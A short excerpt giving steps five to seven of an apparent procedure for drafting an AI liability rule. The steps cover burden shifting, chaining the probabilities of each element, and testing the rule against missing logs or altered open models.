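5. State which burden shifts, on which element, and what evidence would be a sufficient reply.
6. Multiply what remains, using the chance of each element if the earlier ones are true. Count each refusal or missing record once. If the total is low, make sure that a careful developer has a cheap way to clear itself.
7. Repeat the exercise with a weaker link to the source, with no logs, and with an altered open model. If the rule fails in one of these cases, add a separate provision for it instead of making the whole rule harsher.
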